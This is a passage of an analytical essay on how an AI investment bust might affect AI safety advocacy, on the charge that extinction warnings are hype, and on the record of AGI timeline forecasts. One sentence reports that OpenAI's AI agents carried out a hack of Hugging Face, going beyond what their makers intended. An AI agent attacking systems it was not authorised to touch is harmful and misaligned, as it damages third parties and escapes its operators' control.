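People outside the AI safety community also see a crash as an opportunity. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) argues that Congress will rush to pass reforms after a crash, and that these will be weak unless somebody has prepared better ones. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, opposes a bailout and wants Congress to curb circular financing, expand unemployment insurance, separate AI development from the ownership of data centres, and create a new digital regulator.

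None of the eight headings in his plan is about catastrophic risk, although Congress could give the new regulator that job. He also wants the government to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and to pay for AI research that companies stop funding, which might reduce the delay that a bust would bring. A wave of regulation after a crash might therefore not be the kind the AI safety community wants.

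The opening for reform may also be smaller than its supporters hope. In the podcast discussion *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?* (Hendrix, 2025), the journalist Brian Merchant expected a bust to cause more public anger than the 2008 financial crisis did and to leave AI firms "more vulnerable". But Sarah West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, said that reformers were not well placed to take advantage of a bust, though she urged them to make plans. The economist Ryan Cummings expected the Trump administration to try to push share prices back up. A reader of Remmelt's post argued that the American government might support AI companies generously enough to prevent a crash.

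### The hope that believers will think again

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, Bouchard (2025) hopes that a crash would lead them to re-examine their belief that AGI is close, as they re-examined the movement after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of its largest donors. Unlike Todd, Bouchard does not expect funding to dry up.

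Bouchard argues that effective altruists and investors share the same optimism about AI, so heavy losses for investors would strongly suggest that the optimism was misplaced. Bouchard found no serious discussion of AGI in analysts' reports and accepts that investors aren't betting on it, but argues by analogy that their losses would still be evidence about it. A computer that plays chess badly is surely nowhere near AGI, even though one that plays well may not be near it either. Similarly, if AI can't do the fairly ordinary office work that investors are paying for, it is nowhere near being able to do everything.

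That is a good argument if AI companies crash because their products don't work, but a weak one if they crash because of price competition or rising interest rates. Bouchard's evidence that businesses had found few practical uses for AI dates from December 2025, and it looks less convincing after the progress of the past year.

Bouchard fears that people will avoid the lesson in one of two ways. They could reinterpret a failed prediction as a success, for example by saying that AI would have arrived on schedule if safety advocates hadn't slowed it down. Or they could keep postponing the predicted date, as Elon Musk has done about seven times with self-driving Teslas. Staying silent, as Leicht recommends, would presumably be a third way to avoid it.

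Moving the date is sometimes legitimate, as Bouchard acknowledges. If a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, their median date is always about six and a half years away. Each year without AGI makes that date a year later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. Someone who gave AGI a 90 per cent chance of arriving within two years has much more to explain if there is no sign of it by then.

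### How to tell which predictions are right

These predictions are specific enough to check against events.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates lose political capital | Policymakers cite the bust or old forecasts when they reject advocates' proposals, and the boldest forecasters lose the most access | Policymakers go on consulting the same people |
| The public abandons AI safety along with short timelines | Concern falls after a disappointing model, and people dismiss even advocates with long timelines | Concern holds steady, or people welcome the extra time |
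| Safety funding shrinks | Grants fall within a year or two, especially from donors who own AI shares | Grants hold up despite donors' losses |
| Pro-AI policy loses support and populists gain | Legislators cut subsidies, and candidates attack AI companies while mocking talk of catastrophe | Governments keep backing the industry, and candidates gain nothing by attacking it |
| Companies lose the power to block regulation | Companies lobby less, and legislators pass bills that lobbying had stopped before | Governments rescue the companies or relax rules to help them recover |
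| Effective altruists re-examine their belief in imminent AGI | People who expected AGI soon explain what they got wrong, and change their plans | They explain the failure away, or change the date and nothing else |

Several of these predictions could come true together. For example, advocates might lose access in the same year that legislators pass strict laws on data centres. A bust might also change little. One commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* expected larger companies to buy the failed ones and people to keep using AI as before, so that only investors would be outraged.

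Different events would test different predictions. Leicht's prediction requires only that policymakers believe a bubble has burst, so a steep correction might be enough to test it. Piper's requires that AI models disappoint. Remmelt defines a crash as a broad fall in investment or customer spending, so a drop in share prices alone would not test the claim that companies lose their power.

Advocates can also lose standing for reasons unrelated to a bust. People who warn about AI faced a fierce backlash in September 2026 after a widely shared resignation, and Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reported signs that the industry was promoting it. Attributing a loss of standing to a bust would require evidence that it came after prices fell or models disappointed, and that critics cited those events as a reason.

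## The charge that AI risk warnings are part of the hype

Leicht, Piper and Todd all fear that a bust would discredit warnings about AI, even though the warnings don't depend on share prices. Some critics of the AI industry think the warnings would deserve to be discredited, because they helped to push share prices up. If talk of human extinction persuaded investors to back AI, a bust would count against the people who talked that way, much as it would count against analysts who had recommended the shares.

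The accusation spread in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, backed him in a post and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw the post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing.

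Critics make at least four accusations. They say the warnings advertise AI's power, invite rules that favour the biggest companies, distract people from the harm AI already does, and come from people who share the industry's belief in imminent AGI. The last accusation concerns whether the warnings are correct. The others concern motives and effects, and a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it.

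### Where "criti-hype" comes from

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 blog post. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* later applied the term to fears about AI. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) gives his definition as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts a company's inflated claims about its product and then complains about what the product will do.

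Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* gives an example from social media. Some people believed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to swing the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election. As the journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out, their alarm supported Facebook's sales pitch. If advertising on Facebook could change the result of an election, it could presumably also persuade people to buy products.

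Those critics didn't work for Facebook, and they may have been sincere. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the word differently, defining criti-hype as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology, which companies use to help themselves. Evidence that the people who warn about AI are sincere is therefore a good answer to Jones but not to Vinsel.

### Do the warnings advertise AI?

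The journalist Brian Merchant made this accusation against OpenAI in the Los Angeles Times. In the passage Techdirt quotes, he argued that a company selling fearsome power doesn't have to worry about scaring off customers.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, gives a more careful version of the charge. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, which he argues only an extraordinarily powerful technology could justify. A technology that could wipe out civilisation would be powerful enough, and could surely also handle ordinary tasks such as answering emails. Serazio accepts that the dangers may be real, but he thinks that warnings from people like Coxon and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

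In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) similarly says that stories about rogue AI attract press coverage and impress investors. Messer (2026), an enthusiast who expects AI to bring "the most magical age in human history", also says in *The death of humanity* that everyone who tells the extinction story is selling something.

However, much of the AI industry does not promote its products by warning of doom. Nvidia has profited enormously from the boom, yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed talk of extinction as "complete nonsense", according to Direct Message News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon have also played down the danger. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. Companies'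 advertisements show AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter. AI shares also fell after the September warnings, whereas successful hype should have raised them.

This is strong evidence that risk warnings aren't an industry-wide sales technique, but some companies may still use them that way. Anthropic presents itself as more careful than its rivals, so it benefits more from warnings about danger than a chipmaker does. Jacobin describes the reasoning that if conscientious people don't build powerful AI, less scrupulous people will. For someone who accepts this, the danger of AI is a reason to invest in Anthropic or work there.

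Many people who warn about AI have no such company to promote, and some were willing to give up money or a good job to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so he could talk more freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose millions of dollars' worth of OpenAI shares for the right to criticise the company. Hubinger's case is less clear, since he still worked at Anthropic when he spoke.

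The concern is also older than the companies. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that it was "demonstrably false" to call the idea of human extinction from AI a corporate publicity stunt, because researchers had worried about it for decades. Even *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), one of the most hostile accounts of the idea, traces it to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. But companies can exploit an idea they did not invent, and Krueger conceded that executives may sometimes exaggerate the risks to promote their products.

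The accusation of deliberate advertising therefore seems wrong for most academics and campaigners and for the people who resigned, but plausible for some executives. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By 2023, when OpenAI was famous and had rich backers, he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct. He may have dropped a pitch he no longer needed, changed his mind, or found that investors disliked hearing about extinction.

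The charge that warnings advertise AI by accident is harder to rebut, but less damaging. A chemist who warns that a new explosive could flatten a city also tells generals that it works. If that were a reason to keep quiet, nobody could warn about any powerful technology. The charge would matter more if the warnings had attracted a lot of money. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks they have, and says that venture capitalists invest billions more each time somebody predicts the end of the world. He gives no figures that separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products.

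Even if he is right, a bust would not show that the warnings were false. Investors who heard that AI might kill everyone and concluded that it would be profitable made an inference that the warnings didn't support.

### Do they invite rules that favour incumbents?

While Joe Biden was president, Altman suggested at a White House meeting that the government should license the companies it trusted to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, then the head of the rival firm Stability AI, said that licences "are a kinda moat", according to The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all*. In business, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. If a licence cost $20 million a year in audits and paperwork, it would take a thousandth of the revenue of a $20-billion-a-year company but all the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million.

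El Louadi makes the broader claim that the leading companies present themselves as the only people who can make AI safe and so gain immunity from antitrust and privacy law. McNamee (2026), a former investor in Google and Facebook, says in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* that the industry talked about existential risk to make AI seem inevitable and to avoid responsibility for its harmful effects. He is right that seeming inevitable suits the companies. But warnings are a strange way to avoid responsibility, because a company that has publicly said its product could kill people will find it harder to convince a court that it didn't know of the danger.

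The companies' record on regulation also fits this theory poorly. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive models. Those duties would have fallen mainly on incumbents rather than start-ups, so a company seeking protection from competitors would also have had reason to dislike the bill.

The suspicion is reasonable when an executive proposes a rule that their own company can easily meet and its rivals can't. It makes little sense for campaigners who want to stop the companies from growing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports a moratorium on building data centres, in a year when the big technology companies expect to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure. Both facts come from *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* by Scherer,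 one of the fiercest critics of such warnings.

### Do they distract from present harms?

El Louadi sorts AI risks into two levels. The first contains harms he considers observable, such as lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies. The second contains superintelligence with the wrong goals and AI that repeatedly improves itself, which he considers speculative and almost impossible to address yet. He argues that attention to the second level wastes money and policymakers' time, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse. He adds that the investment bubble has inflated the fear of extinction.

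The linguist Emily Bender has long said similar things. She accused companies, in remarks to the BBC, of diverting attention from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers (reproduced in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the policy debate in September 2026, and thinks this has happened at least once a year since 2023.

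Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, thinks the neglected danger is the bubble itself. He notes that the eight most valuable American companies, all heavily exposed to AI, make up nearly 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500 index. Much of their spending depends on debt from lightly regulated private lenders, and the Trump administration has allowed workers' retirement accounts to invest in those lenders' funds. Scherer complains that the politicians best placed to warn about the bubble are worrying about superintelligence instead. His example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who gave a speech about existential risk in February and then met Yudkowsky.

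A bust would make this complaint much more persuasive. People who had lost their savings might well ask why Congress had spent its time on superintelligence. That would be a fair criticism of Congress's priorities, but the bust would not be evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous.

It is less clear that warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns. An experiment on readers found no sign of it, although it could still happen in a legislature, where time is limited. The warnings can also bring allies together. Scherer himself suggests that Sanders sees Yudkowsky as a useful ally against data centres, and Sanders still talks about workers.

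The critics also disagree about which harms are real and which are hype. El Louadi counts job losses among the documented harms and says more than 300 million jobs are "at risk". Scherer thinks fears of mass job losses are as speculative as fears of extinction, and that employers use the job fears to bully workers into accepting lower pay. A figure for jobs at risk is a forecast, so El Louadi's first level includes predictions as well as harms that have already happened.

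His evidence against the second level is even weaker. He argues that sixty years without an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, should make people sceptical that one is near. But for most of those years computers couldn't write useful programs, so nobody should have expected an explosion whether or not Good was right. El Louadi also shows that spending on AI research has risen while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores on a test with a maximum of 100 must rise more slowly as they approach it. Much of the rest of his evidence is out of date because of progress since November 2025.

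McNamee's list of present harms includes the recent hacks of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and of Australian government agencies. He treats them as negligence by AI companies, and they may well have been. But OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face hack, and the people McNamee accuses of hype have warned for years that AI agents would do things their makers hadn't intended.

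The distraction charge is fair when made against an executive who answers a question about copyright by talking about superintelligence, or against journalists who report a frightening percentage without asking where it came from, as Jones says many did in September. It is much less fair when made against a researcher who studies one danger while other people study others.

### Do they share the industry's belief in imminent AGI?

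Scherer also objects, on strategic grounds, that politicians who accept that AI is about to transform the world can debate only the consequences, and so end up debating on the industry's terms. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball also argues that the industry has set the terms, helped by a long history of stories about intelligent machines. He is dismayed that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best. He thinks the line between boosters and doomers is less clear than it seems, and that critics should challenge how both groups frame the subject rather than argue over probabilities.

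This is a good reason to ask for evidence, but a belief isn't false because an industry finds it useful. Scherer tries to show that the belief is false by arguing that language models only predict text, so errors are built into them, and by citing a 2025 study in which AI made programmers 19 per cent slower. But systems that predict text can still do difficult work, and the study tested tools that are now old. His argument about the bubble doesn't depend on these points. He points out that many data-centre loans fall due within a few years, so a crash is likely even if the AI revolution merely takes longer than investors expect.

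Some critics of AI dislike this line of attack. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* accepts that there is plenty of hype, but calls exposing it "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening. Its examples include AI tools that have got people into trouble for what they said. Such tools can hurt people even if they don't work as well as advertised.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of why belief in AGI lasts. Ordinary hype promises results soon, and people are disappointed when they don't come. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so nobody can check the promise and investors can keep paying for it. Vague promises are also easier to revise. The makers of a general-purpose technology that fails at one task can propose another use for it, which the makers of a failed insulin can't easily do.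 On this account, talk of existential risk helps sustain the hype by letting venture capitalists present an extreme gamble as a moral duty.

The theory implies that belief in AGI could survive a bust with little damage. It fits some promises about AGI well, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that people who warn about AI think AGI is imminent. Coxon's date of 2030 will be easy to check, and although Ord's very wide forecast is much harder to check, it isn't a prediction that AGI is imminent.

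Gary Marcus agrees with the AI safety community more than his tone suggests, but he objects to predictions that AGI is near. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and says that even 10 or 20 years is not a lot of time. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who wanted to slow AI down ended up speeding it up, because their predictions gave the companies free publicity. He also fears that nobody will listen when AGI really is close.

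Marcus thinks these predictions made the politics of military AI worse. Amodei refused to let the American government use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance, or for autonomous drones without a human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, rejected those conditions and made a deal with OpenAI, on terms that Marcus considers weak. He suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because people who warned about AGI had helped convince Washington that language models were vital to national survival. Armed forces may now use unreliable systems in war, and many people could die as a result.

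This is possible, but Marcus offers no evidence about what influenced Hegseth, and he himself says "perhaps". The companies were making the same claims about their products, and rivalry with China gave the Pentagon its own reasons to want those products. The companies' history offers better evidence that warnings about AI can backfire. As Jacobin notes, OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind, partly out of fear of dangerous AI. Some of the people most worried about AI therefore helped start the race. That is a serious criticism of those founders and their funders, but it doesn't apply to critics who opposed the race from outside.

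A person can also reject the industry's view of the future without thinking that AI is hype. *AI as Normal Technology* observed in 2025 that utopians and pessimists both tend to treat AI as if it were a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still think that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to remove those limits. To the researchers' surprise, some of the industry's strongest critics expect the same, so these critics concentrate on slowing AI down.

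Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some enthusiasts say superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. Sceptics reply that new drugs would still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics are right but should also ask whether trials could be made faster without becoming less safe. They take the idea of self-improving AI seriously enough to test it. In their first results, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected, although the agents do far better on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The researchers regard alignment as one of many defences, and resilience as the most neglected.

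This version of the charge is the most durable because it doesn't depend on AI being weak. People who fear a loss of control can reply that a dangerous system might cause harm before most organisations had adopted it. The clinical trials that slow down a new drug wouldn't slow down a system that had already broken into a company's computers. The two sides then disagree about how much such a system could do without people's cooperation.

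A bust caused by disappointing models would count against anyone who said AGI was imminent, whether they were selling AI or warning about it. It would not refute the case for AI safety made by someone like Piper, which never depended on AGI arriving soon.

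## Timeline forecasts and their record

How much a disappointment should count against someone who said AGI was imminent depends on what they predicted and how sure they were. Several people who warn about AI have published forecasts with dates and probabilities, and enough time has passed to compare some of these forecasts with what happened.

The best-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), is a story about how AI might develop over the next few years. In it, AI agents are clumsy in 2025, AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. In one of the story's two endings, the company keeps racing and its AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

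Daniel Kokotajlo already had a reputation as a forecaster. In 2021 he wrote a blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a later reader could mistake the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", though Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and so is not a neutral judge.

### What "2027" meant

A forecaster can summarise a timeline as a single year by giving the mode, which is the most likely year, or the median, which is the year when the total chance reaches 50 per cent. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 4 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 11 per cent in 2029 and 8 per cent in 2030, with 44 per cent left for later or never. The mode is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is a 78 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of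 that year. The median is 2030.

A scenario date is the date on which something happens in one story. If a writer builds the story by repeatedly choosing the most likely next event, events will tend to come too early, because the story leaves out every delay that is individually unlikely. Suppose AGI needs two breakthroughs in sequence, and each has a 60 per cent chance of taking one year and a 40 per cent chance of taking three. In the story, each takes one year, so AGI arrives after two years. But that has only a 36 per cent chance of happening, while AGI has a 48 per cent chance of taking four years.

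Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote their scenario one period at a time, although they say 2027 was also their modal year. It was Kokotajlo's median when they started drafting. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, but they kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year and changing it would have meant a lot of rewriting. Eli Lifland, another co-author, had a median of 2031. Alexander told readers at the launch to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

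Many readers took 2027 for a prediction anyway, understandably, because the year is in the title, the first sentence begins "We predict", and the authors call the scenario their best guess. They explained the difference between mode and median in a footnote, and added a note about it to the introduction only in November 2025.

Newspapers made the confusion worse when the dates moved. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project, the research group Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that such articles compared an old mode with a new median and attributed Lifland's settings in the project's forecasting model to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years, while the gap between his old mode and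 new median was well over three. The complaint is fair, but the project had put a year in its title, and readers were likely to remember the year and forget the qualifications.

### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published a history of both men's median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which it defines as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Some of the early figures are reconstructions.

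| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast later after correcting errors in the timelines model, and because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo also moved his forecast later, saying in November that events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

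In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's measurable predictions was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, so a year's worth of predicted progress took about eighteen months. The scenario had AI scoring 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. Its revenue, at roughly $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

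The authors scored their own predictions, and the result depends on how they averaged them. Weighting every prediction equally would have raised the figure to 75 per cent. The newsletter Second Thoughts, by contrast, considered the 65 per cent too generous. It pointed out that the figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's boost to software development was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had forecast by then. This was a strong objection, because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research.

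During 2026 the forecasts moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in August, and much more on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such an AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without its AI ones. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

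The main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7, which would mean progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the measure where that forecast had looked weakest. Less than three months earlier, their model had given such a speed-up by November a less than 4 per cent chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

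Other evidence points the same way. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its report, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in the five months to August 2026, and OpenAI's figures on automated research also support shorter timelines.

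Still, the November forecast depends heavily on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the bottom of that range AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and say their modelling may contain errors. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

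Forecasters outside the group have mostly predicted later dates. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Metaculus community expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and "general AI" in July 2033. Metaculus's stricter definition, for "general AI", includes a robotics test, so the five-year gap partly reflects expectations about when machines will have manual dexterity. Both forecasts were made well before the METR report. Two weeks after that report, Croxton (2026) wrote in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

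### Amodei's 90 per cent

Dario Amodei made a much shorter-term prediction in March 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

By September 2025, Amodei's March prediction was nowhere near true of the software industry as a whole. In October he defended it by saying that it was true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies Anthropic worked with. That may well have been accurate, but in March he had not limited the prediction to Anthropic and its customers. More than a year later, Anthropic was reporting that Claude had written over 90 per cent of its new code, according to a headline in Linford (2026), *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*. Even a share that high doesn't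 show that programmers contribute little, since somebody has to decide what the code should do and check that it does it.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the prediction as a miss. By September 2026 the site had settled five forecasts, of which only one, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Three of the four misses came from Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who all run AI companies. The other was Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The site collects the most publicized predictions, so a poor score is to be expected, and it is better evidence about executives' publicity than about forecasting in general.

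The executives' forecasts did better in a larger comparison by Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. It found that AI company leaders were a little too optimistic over the previous eighteen months, while nearly everyone else expected too little progress. Someone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

### The sceptics' record

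In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best model would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He thinks his forecast was too low partly because he assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might fade.

Specialists did no better on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted rapid progress of this kind, and Gary Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

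Marcus also made one of the best-known claims that progress was ending. In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he suggested that the gains from scaling might already be running out. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much better than its predecessors. Marcus has since said that he meant particular weaknesses, such as unreliable reasoning and invented facts. The essay does discuss those, and later models still had them. But it failed as a forecast about progress in general, which is how most people read the title.

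Progress also outpaced more cautious forecasts. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, in hours of skilled human work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other subjects, expected 3.5. Todd notes that models had already passed three hours in April.

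The errors haven't all been in one direction, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* assesses a survey whose respondents expected AI to score 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81 per cent. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd's own forecast for AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. Someone who predicted in 2025 that AI would soon do remarkable mathematics while most of the economy carried on as before would have a better record than many boosters or sceptics.

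Claims without dates are harder to score. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. It found that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They gave no deadline, and nobody has built AI that beats experts at everything, so their view hasn't yet been proved wrong.

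A defender of the 76 per cent could also say that progress since then did not come from scaling alone. Companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and have given models better tools and more computing time per answer. But companies were already selling models trained with reinforcement learning when AAAI published its results, and Todd finds that all of these methods have kept working. The respondents may still be right about AGI, but their view is much harder to hold with confidence than it was in 2025.

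The latest sceptical case is also unresolved. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, questioned whether self-improving AI would lead to a sudden take-off. METR's estimate, published less than six weeks later, is evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. But a doubling of the pace at one company is not an explosion, and growth might level off.

### Revising or postponing?

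Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, and a median date can move later merely because time has passed. So a list of changed dates doesn't show that anyone avoided admitting a failed prediction. A better test is the probability the forecaster gave beforehand to what actually happened.

Two people can both say for three years that AGI might come soon, both move their medians back by three years when it doesn't, and still have very different records. If Ann gave AGI a 10 per cent chance each year, she gave three years without it a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. If Bob kept saying there was a 90 per cent chance within two years, and spread that risk evenly, he gave AGI about a 68 per cent chance each year and three years without it only a 3 per cent chance. The outcome was about 23 times as probable under Ann's forecasts as under Bob's, so it counts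 much more heavily against Bob. If he now says "90 per cent within two years" again, he is postponing the date without taking that evidence into account.

The test requires forecasters to attach a probability to a definite event and, if they change the date, to keep the same event or at least admit to changing it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. He may have had excellent reasons, but a date without a probability doesn't tell us how surprised he should have been. Amodei does poorly on this test because his defence replaced code in general with code at certain companies, and Marcus's defence of his essay has the same fault.

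Kokotajlo does better. None of his recorded median dates has passed yet, so he was not replacing an expired one when he moved his median to 2030. His dates have moved in both directions, and when the November evidence contradicted his group's model, the group published the embarrassing figure of 4 per cent and looked for the mistake. However, his forecasts are hard to refute for another reason, which is how wide they are. In January 2026, his 80 per cent interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. A range that wide is honest if he is that uncertain, but hardly anything could prove it wrong, so his predictions about the next year or two are more informative than his median.

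Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research offers a good example of how to revise a forecast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lengthened his timeline because the unusually fast progress he had thought quite possible in 2025 had not happened. He later shortened it again, and in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* he identified his mistake. He had expected that when results were easy to check, AI could manage software tasks about 4 times as long as those in METR's tests, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long.

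Greenblatt has also tried to make other people's forecasts easier to test. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gives the company some credit for making a prediction, sets out what would count as the prediction coming true, and explains why he thinks it probably won't. He wishes Anthropic had also predicted intermediate steps, so that people could tell earlier whether the forecast was on track.

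The AI Futures Project's new forecast can be checked at the end of 2027. Suppose one forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 70 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, another gives it 10 per cent, and it doesn't arrive. The first forecaster gave that outcome a 30 per cent chance and the second gave it 90 per cent, so the result favours the second by three to one. This is an ordinary miss, and people should trust the first forecaster somewhat less. If both give the same probabilities for 2028 and it again fails to arrive, the combined record favours the second by nine to one.

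## The scaling-plateau reports of 2024 and the DeepSeek sell-off

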